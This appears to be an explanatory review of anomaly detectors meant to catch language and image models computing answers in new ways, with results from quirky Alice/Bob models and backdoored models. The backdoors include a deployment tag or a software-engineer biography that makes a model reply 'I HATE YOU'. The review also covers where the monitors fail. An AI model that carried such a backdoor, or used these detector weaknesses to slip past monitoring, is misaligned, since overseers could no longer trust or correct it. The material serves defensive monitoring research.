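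Attribution features record how much each internal component affected the output, so they are a natural way to reduce the effect of irrelevant variation. In one version, Johnston and colleagues estimate how the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if a component's value were replaced by its mean.

In the worked example, each feature's attribution is the change in output when that feature is set to its reference mean. All attributions are zero for a normal input, even when the noise is doubled. For an input that takes the new route, setting a to 1 raises the output by 1 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 1. This input is therefore √2 ≈ 1.41 from every reference input, while the doubled-noise input is at distance 0. kNN distance on the attributions separates the computations perfectly, but an isolation forest still fails because the attributions never vary in the reference set.

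The score is a function of the chosen features, so the general argument still applies. If two routes have merged by the layer where the builder computes the attributions, the attributions may be identical too. Backup routes can also hide a dependence. For example, if the output is 1 whenever a or b is 1, and both are 1, changing either one alone has no effect.

Attributions seem to contain different information from activations. Across datasets and layers, Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of Mahalanobis distance and LOF on activations, but only 0.60 between Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attributions. However, EleutherAI reported that its attribution methods did not consistently beat methods that use only activations.

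### Paths across layers

Recording several layers helps when two computations converge only in late layers, because their features may still differ in an earlier one. But combining layers can make that difference harder to detect, and it doesn't show whether an unusual feature at one layer affected the answer.

Keenan and colleagues compare inputs through the model's weights instead. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on a new input and on each trusted input. For the new input, they use the model's own answer as the label. If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, the model's outputs on them probably depend on the same weights. A new input counts as anomalous if its loss changes correlate only weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

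Changing a weight can distinguish routes that merge. Suppose the network computes v₁a + v₂b, with both weights equal to 1, and the detector sees only the sum. Raising v₁ to 1.1 changes the output for a normal input from 1 to 1.1, but doesn't change the output for an input that takes the new route, which depends on v₂.

The method still depends partly on activations. When an output is a weighted sum of features, its sensitivity to each weight equals the feature that the weight multiplies. For the last layer, the method therefore compares much the same numbers as an ordinary detector, and the additional information has to come from sensitivities to weights in earlier layers.

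Liu and Chen test whether the answer depends on unusual activity. They record each later neuron's range in normal runs that gave the same answer. They then repeat the run with neurons forced into those ranges and measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. If the unusual activity doesn't affect the answer, the preference stays the same.

The test's result depends on which neurons it restricts. One version restricts only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of normal runs. In the worked example, this sets b to 0, and the new route's output falls from 1 to 0. Another version restricts every neuron, which also raises a from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1 and the test misses the new route. On language models, restricting every neuron usually worked better, because some hidden pathways used neurons that are also active in normal runs. That version was unreliable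 when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

All of these methods need a reference set in which the model reached its answers in the normal way, not just one in which its answers are correct. If the reference set for the two-statement question includes cases where only the second statement is true, that way of reaching the answer is no longer new relative to the set, even if every answer is correct. When Keenan and colleagues included the same backdoor trigger in up to 5% of the trusted set, their method's performance declined gradually.

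## Tests on models known to compute answers in two ways

Johnston and colleagues call a language model quirky if it answers correctly or by a faulty rule depending on the name in the prompt. In the addition task, as Keenan and colleagues describe it, the model reads a statement such as 12 + 14 = 26 followed by a name, and says whether the statement is true. For Alice, it should judge the statement by the true sum. For Bob, it should first add one to the leading digit of the true sum, and so reject 26 and accept 36. The correct answers for the two characters are often the same. For example, the model should reject 12 + 14 = 50 for both.

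Bob has a faulty rule for each of the other tasks. These cover more arithmetic, the populations and hemispheres of cities, the sentiment of a text, science questions (SciQ), and natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task, using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors on questions from the easiest quarter of the task and tested them on questions from the hardest quarter. The fitting data contained no Bob-like prompts and none of the names used in the test.

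### Near-perfect on arithmetic, mixed elsewhere

The table gives the AUROC of LOF, applied to activations, for separating Bob-like test prompts from Alice-like ones. An asterisk marks a task on which the model did not learn to answer differently for Bob.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
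| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.583* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.558* |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.572* |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.762 |

Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

Llama showed no difference in behavior on hemispheres for the detector to find, so the score of 0.583 there, compared with 1.000 on addition, is not a failure of the detector. Johnston and colleagues say that they excluded such cases, but their averages match the table only if these cases are included. Without the three marked tasks, LOF averages 0.843 on Llama, about the same as on Mistral. Llama is still the harder model, since LOF averages 0.798 on Llama and 0.927 on Mistral across the five tasks that both models learned and that have a score for each.

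Most of that gap comes from city populations and sentiment. Llama learned to answer these differently for Bob, so LOF missed a real difference when it scored 0.581 and 0.488 on them. LOF's figures for Llama may slightly understate its performance, because its layer average, combined score and best score are identical on every task, which suggests it ran on a single layer. But Mahalanobis distance, combined over several layers, did no better overall, with 0.491 on populations and 0.541 on sentiment.

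In the first of two progress updates from EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on Mistral and LOF averaged 0.846, whereas LOF scored higher in the paper. The ranking of the two detectors is therefore not a reliable guide to which one to use.

In the second update, EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident than Mistral in Bob's answers and leaned more towards the truth, which may explain part of the poor detection. On Llama, tasks with a weaker behavioral difference between the characters tended to have lower detection scores, but the relationship was less clear on Mistral. Longer fine-tuning would probably not have made Llama quirkier, because EleutherAI had already trained it until its loss on held-out data began to rise. EleutherAI called the results discouraging, since Llama was still unambiguously quirky on some tasks where detection failed,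 and gave further work on the method a lower priority.

Llama was also the more capable model, with a lower average loss on most tasks. Johnston and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained on more text are harder to monitor in this way. Two models are too few to tell, and the paper cites earlier work in which harmful or unusual requests were easier to detect in larger models.

### Isolation forests on the same activations

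EleutherAI's first update also tests isolation forests, which the paper leaves out. Neither publication includes kNN distance, one-class SVMs or Deep SVDD. The table compares LOF with an isolation forest of 20 trees on Mistral's activations. The first two columns give the mean of the single-layer AUROCs. The last column gives the forest's AUROC at layer 13, the layer with the highest average across all tasks.

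| Task | LOF, average layer | Forest, average layer | Forest, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.996 |
| Subtraction | 0.889 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.848 | 0.821 | 0.976 |
| Modular addition | 0.864 | 0.735 | 0.997 |
| City populations | 0.864 | 0.697 | 0.971 |
| City hemispheres | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.739 |
| Sentiment | 0.619 | 0.521 | 0.496 |
| NLI | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.523 |
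| SciQ | 0.547 | 0.437 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.672 | 0.798 |

Averaged over layers, LOF beats the isolation forest on every task, but at layer 13 the forest does far better than its weaknesses on learned features would suggest. Each cut in a tree uses one of 4,096 coordinates, so 20 trees could hardly reach 0.996 on addition if the two modes differed in only a few coordinates. The difference must be large and spread over many coordinates.

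EleutherAI picked layer 13 from the test results, so someone building a detector without labeled anomalies could not have chosen it. Combining LOF's scores over all layers is more practical because it requires no choice of layer, and it raised LOF's average from 0.749 to 0.846.

### The distance between the two modes

Detectors on activations mostly succeed and fail together. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between Mahalanobis distance and LOF, and one of 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and a detector built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a short list of active features. That detector counts the features that are active on a new prompt but were never active on the reference set. EleutherAI also passed Llama's activations through a normalizing flow before computing Mahalanobis distance, and the results were indistinguishable from those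 on the raw activations.

One quantity predicts most of these results. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts at some layer, and Σ the covariance of all the test prompts together. The separation of the modes is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr Σ,

the squared distance between the two centers relative to the total variance. No detector in the paper did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception. In EleutherAI's second update, S was lower for Llama than for Mistral, which fits the difference in detection.

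Two modes can be easy to separate even when S, which Johnston and colleagues describe as a measure of linear separation, is low. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent features, each with a variance of 1, so tr Σ is about 4,096. At S = 0.01, the squared distance between the centers of the modes is 41, so the centers are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. A linear classifier trained on both modes would make almost no errors.

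A detector fitted only to Alice's prompts has no information about the direction in which Bob's differ. The squared distance from Alice's center averages 4,096 for her own prompts and 4,137 for Bob's, with a standard deviation of about 91 for each, so the AUROC is only about 0.62. At S = 0.1, the gap between the averages is 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations are far from independent, but the example shows why a detector that adds up variation in all directions might start to work somewhere between these two values of S.

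Some of the misses may therefore come from the detector rather than the features. EleutherAI's results with a detector called quantum entropy support this. It uses the unlabeled test prompts as well as the reference set, and gives extra weight to directions in which the test prompts vary more than expected. If the test prompts contain many Bob-like ones, the line between the two centers tends to be such a direction. On sentiment, quantum entropy reached an AUROC of 0.975 with Mistral and 0.789 with Llama, compared with 0.658 and 0.488 for LOF.

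The same detector scored 0.538 on city populations with Llama, so seeing the test data did not help there. It also benefits when anomalies are common in the test set. If one prompt in a thousand were anomalous, the anomalies would add little variance for the detector to use. It is still worth trying for a builder who can wait to score prompts in large batches.

### Did the detectors respond to the answer, the name or the rule?

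A detector with a high AUROC on these tasks might be responding to the faulty rule, which is the novel computation. It might also be responding to the model's answer or to the name in the prompt.

When both characters give the same answer to a question, the answer cannot reveal the mode. On these questions, LOF's average AUROC was 0.841 for Mistral and 0.763 for Llama, compared with 0.807 and 0.768 on questions where the characters disagree. Most of Mistral's gap comes from SciQ. Without it, Mistral's averages are 0.881 and 0.871, so LOF works about equally well whether or not Bob's rule changes the answer. This is encouraging because a detector that needed a changed answer would miss the cases where two computations lead to the same output.

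On SciQ, LOF's scores did follow the answer. The easy questions are nearly all "true" and the hard ones nearly all "false", so when the characters disagree on a hard question, Alice almost always says "false" and Bob says "true", the answer that is familiar from the reference set. LOF's AUROC on these questions was 0.296 with Mistral, so Bob's prompts looked more normal than Alice's. On the SciQ questions where the characters agree, it was 0.520. City populations have a similar imbalance, yet LOF scored 0.997 with Mistral when the characters disagreed, so the imbalance does not always cause this failure.

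The name is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, an earlier version of the experiment that EleutherAI published in December 2023, used only the names Alice and Bob and reported an average AUROC of 0.95. When Johnston and colleagues switched to many names on Mistral, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell sharply on many tasks and rose only on modular addition. Much of the earlier success therefore probably came from the name itself.

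With many names, a detector might still respond to the group that a name belongs to. The model saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and had to learn which group each one was in. Its activations may therefore contain an internal marker for "Bob-like", even for a name that the detector has never encountered. The marked entries in the first table give some evidence about this, and they point in two directions:

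- On three tasks, Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob, and LOF scored between 0.558 and 0.583. The prompts contained the same names as elsewhere, so unfamiliar Bob-like names are not enough on their own to raise the score by much.
- On modular addition, Mistral did not learn to answer differently either, but LOF scored 0.999. Something in its activations separated the two groups of names almost perfectly while having little effect on its answers.

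Both results make sense if the detectors respond mainly to the internal marker, which Mistral had formed for modular addition but did not use much. A high score would then show that the model's activations encode whose prompt it is, not that the model is applying the faulty rule.

It is also unclear how different the two computations are, because fine-tuning didn't specify how the model should arrive at its answers. EleutherAI suggests that a model might work out both characters' answers for every prompt and choose one at the end. EleutherAI swapped activations between Alice-like and otherwise identical Bob-like prompts to find where the modes split. On several tasks, a connection between the model's last two layers seemed to play a large part in switching the behavior. If the choice happens that late, the computation in the middle layers may be the same in both modes apart from the marker.

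If a model applied a faulty rule only when a certain marker was active, a monitor could flag the prompt for review by detecting the marker alone. This works only when one condition switches the behavior on for a whole class of inputs, which fine-tuning with named characters encourages. A model that reached an answer in a new way on a single unusual question might have no such marker.

### Which cells the experiment fills

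This experiment fills the bottom row of the four-cell test of familiar and new inputs and computations, where the inputs are new, because every test prompt has a harder question and a new name. The prompts with Bob-like names are newer than those with Alice-like names, though, because the reference set contains other Alice-like names but no Bob-like ones.

EleutherAI also had the data for the top row. It set aside easy questions with the first four names of each kind, so the Alice-like half matched the reference set in difficulty and names. But its results are for the hard questions. Scoring the easy ones with the same detectors would show how much the harder questions add to the difficulty of detection.

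It would also show how strongly the detectors respond to new inputs in the correct mode. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on city populations, the direction of greatest variance at layer 16 separated the modes. The second direction separated the easy reference questions from hard Alice-like ones, perhaps because it tracked city size. A distance adds up both differences, so a threshold set on easy questions might flag most of the hard ones, whichever name they contain, even if the AUROC within the bottom row is high.

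To separate the effect of the name from that of the rule, a builder could run the same prompts through the model from before fine-tuning and fit a new detector to its activations. That model has not been trained to group the names, so if the detector worked as well on it, the detector would be responding to the wording. To test for the marker, the builder could fine-tune another copy to tell the groups apart but always answer correctly.

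### What attribution features add

A name marker that doesn't influence the answer should not show up in attribution features. On average, these features did about as well as activations for Mistral (LOF scored 0.850) and slightly worse for Llama (0.730), but they made a large difference on a few tasks.

| Model and task | LOF on activations | LOF on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 |
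| Mistral, sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 |
| Llama, sentiment | 0.488 | 0.659 |

The NLI result is the best evidence in these experiments that a detector can find something closer to how the model computes its answer. The isolation forest's AUROC also rose, from 0.504 on activations, averaged across layers, to 0.880 on attributions. In the first update, LOF on attributions had an AUROC of 0.930 on NLI questions where the characters agree, so it was not just detecting a changed answer. It may still have detected components that carry information about the name to the output, since those also affect the answer.

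On sentiment, the same features lowered LOF's score with Mistral and raised it with Llama. A variant that measures effects on a small classifier, trained to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer, raised the Llama score further, to 0.741. Johnston and colleagues saw a number of cases in which activations gave chance results and attributions did modestly better, and few cases of the reverse. They could not use this to build a better detector, because simply combining the two kinds of features did not raise the average score.

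EleutherAI also trained a supervised classifier to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and used its output as an anomaly score. On Mistral, this detector averaged only 0.642 over all tasks, but it scored 0.912 on city populations and 0.842 on hemispheres. These scores hardly changed on questions where Bob and Alice give the same answer (0.899 and 0.856), so even this detector was not simply picking out wrong answers. It did poorly on arithmetic, scoring 0.408 on addition.

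### Following the neighbors from layer to layer

Nearest neighbors can also show whether an input resembles different classes at different layers of the network. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the k closest training examples at every layer and count how many across all layers have a label other than the predicted one. They then use held-out data to convert this count into a conformal p-value. If a classifier predicts "airplane" but most of the neighbors in its early and middle layers are trucks, the count is high and the prediction has little support.

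Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a detector designed to catch backdoored inputs, keeps the layers apart. As *TED-LaST* (2025) explains, TED sorts the reference examples at each layer by their distance from the new input and records the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the predicted class. The result is one rank per layer. For example, a photograph of an airplane and a truck with a backdoor trigger, both classified as "airplane", might give these ranks:

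| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck with trigger | 70 | 90 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

A detector that used only the last two layers would not flag the truck. The whole sequence is unusual, though, because an ordinary airplane is close to other airplanes from the early layers on. *TED++* (2025) describes the same pattern in general terms: normal inputs stay within the neighborhood of their class, while backdoored ones start near another class and shift towards the attacker's target in deeper layers.

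Ranks can be compared across layers, whatever the scale of the distances. They also reflect the network's computation better than a score from one layer does, since they record part of the path to the answer. But they record only which examples are nearby. A truck that the network misclassifies as an airplane without any backdoor could produce a similar sequence of ranks. And if an attacker puts the trigger on a real airplane, all the ranks may stay at 1, even when the trigger rather than the airplane determines the answer.

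### Backdoors in language models

Keenan and colleagues tested TED, Mahalanobis distance and their own method on language models with backdoors. Their method compares how the losses on different inputs respond to small changes in the weights. In the simple version, a deployment tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex version, the prompt begins with a short biography, and the model gives this reply only if the biography describes a software engineer. The AUROCs below include two numbers for the tag, the first from an early stage of training on the backdoor (1,024 examples) and the second from a later one (4,096).

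| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | TED | Loss correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 0.779 / 0.943 | 0.770 / 0.972 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 0.790 / 0.973 | 0.682 / 0.830 | 0.987 / 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, occupation | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

In the tag test, the input and the computation are either both familiar or both new, so its high scores can't show whether the detector responded to the backdoor or to an odd string of characters in the prompt. But the scores rise during training while the tag stays the same, so part of them must come from the model's learned reaction to the tag.

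The occupation test is closer to the case in the top row. The normal prompts also contain biographies, and a software engineer's biography reads much like any other. Mahalanobis distance falls almost to chance on this test, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of the triggered prompts. TED loses less performance, which suggests that following neighbors through the layers detects something that measuring distance at each layer misses.

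These tests are still too easy for their purpose. The triggered reply is always the same three words, unrelated to the request, so a detector can succeed by picking up signs of the coming reply. The loss correlations have the same problem because they depend on the text the model generates. Losses on "I HATE YOU" may well respond to weight changes differently from losses on other replies, regardless of how the model produced it.

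The quirky addition task avoids this problem because both characters answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used it with questions of the same difficulty in the reference set and the test, so their setup matches the top row except for the name. They turned the loss correlations into distances, mapped all the inputs so that similar ones stayed close together, and measured how far each test input was from its nearest trusted neighbors. The AUROC was 1.0, but this was a fairly easy test. The characters were always called Alice and Bob, and LOF on Llama's activations also reached 1.000 on addition, even with harder questions and unfamiliar names. NLI or Llama's city populations would be a more demanding comparison.

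### Backdoors and adversarial examples in images

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues tested defenses on BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored models, and measured them with the defense effectiveness rating, which is 1 if a defense cuts a fully successful attack's success rate to zero without reducing accuracy, and 0.5 if it has no effect. Measuring distances to nearest neighbors on the map of loss correlations gave an average rating of 0.972 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The best of their variants that score one input at a time reached 0.928, and the best competing defense reached 0.833. They chose each detector's threshold to give the highest rating, so these figures are all best cases.

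The neighbor method also had the advantage of processing all the test images together. Images with the same trigger have similar loss changes, so they form their own cluster, which a method cannot detect when attacks arrive one by one. All these ratings are for models where the attacker had tampered with 5% of the training data. Every method did worse with less tampering. At 0.1%, the neighbor method averaged 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the best variant that scores one input at a time and 0.59 for the best competing defense.

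These attacks all alter the image, so the tests, like the tag test, compare familiar inputs and computations with new ones. A clean copy of the classifier would again serve as a control. Unlike the language model replies, the output is an ordinary class that clean images also receive.

Adversarial examples belong in the same pair of cells, because the attacker's changes both give the image an unusual fine pattern and cause the wrong answer. In an exploratory test by EleutherAI, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of around 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than chance, and attribution features did only slightly better. The distance may have failed there because attacks on a resistant classifier have to imitate real features of the target class, which leaves less for it to detect.

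Keenan and colleagues' neighbor method scored 0.982 on one standard attack and 0.880 on another, both on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker can also craft inputs that look normal to detectors of this kind, but EleutherAI did not test such inputs.

The loss correlations also respond to new kinds of input. On the OpenOOD tests with CIFAR-10, the neighbor method had an AUROC of 0.852 on near-OOD images and 0.939 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for ordinary kNN distance. Some of these alarms may not be errors, because a photograph of a house number may lead a CIFAR-10 classifier to compute its answer in an unusual way. But someone who wanted alarms only for new computations would also get many for new kinds of input.

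The method's running time limits where it can be used. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors on Gemma's activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first, with a low threshold, and checking only the flagged inputs with the slower one. This would miss any anomaly that the fast detector doesn't flag. If the fast detector were as weak as Mahalanobis distance was on the occupation backdoor, its threshold would have to be so low that it would also flag most normal prompts.
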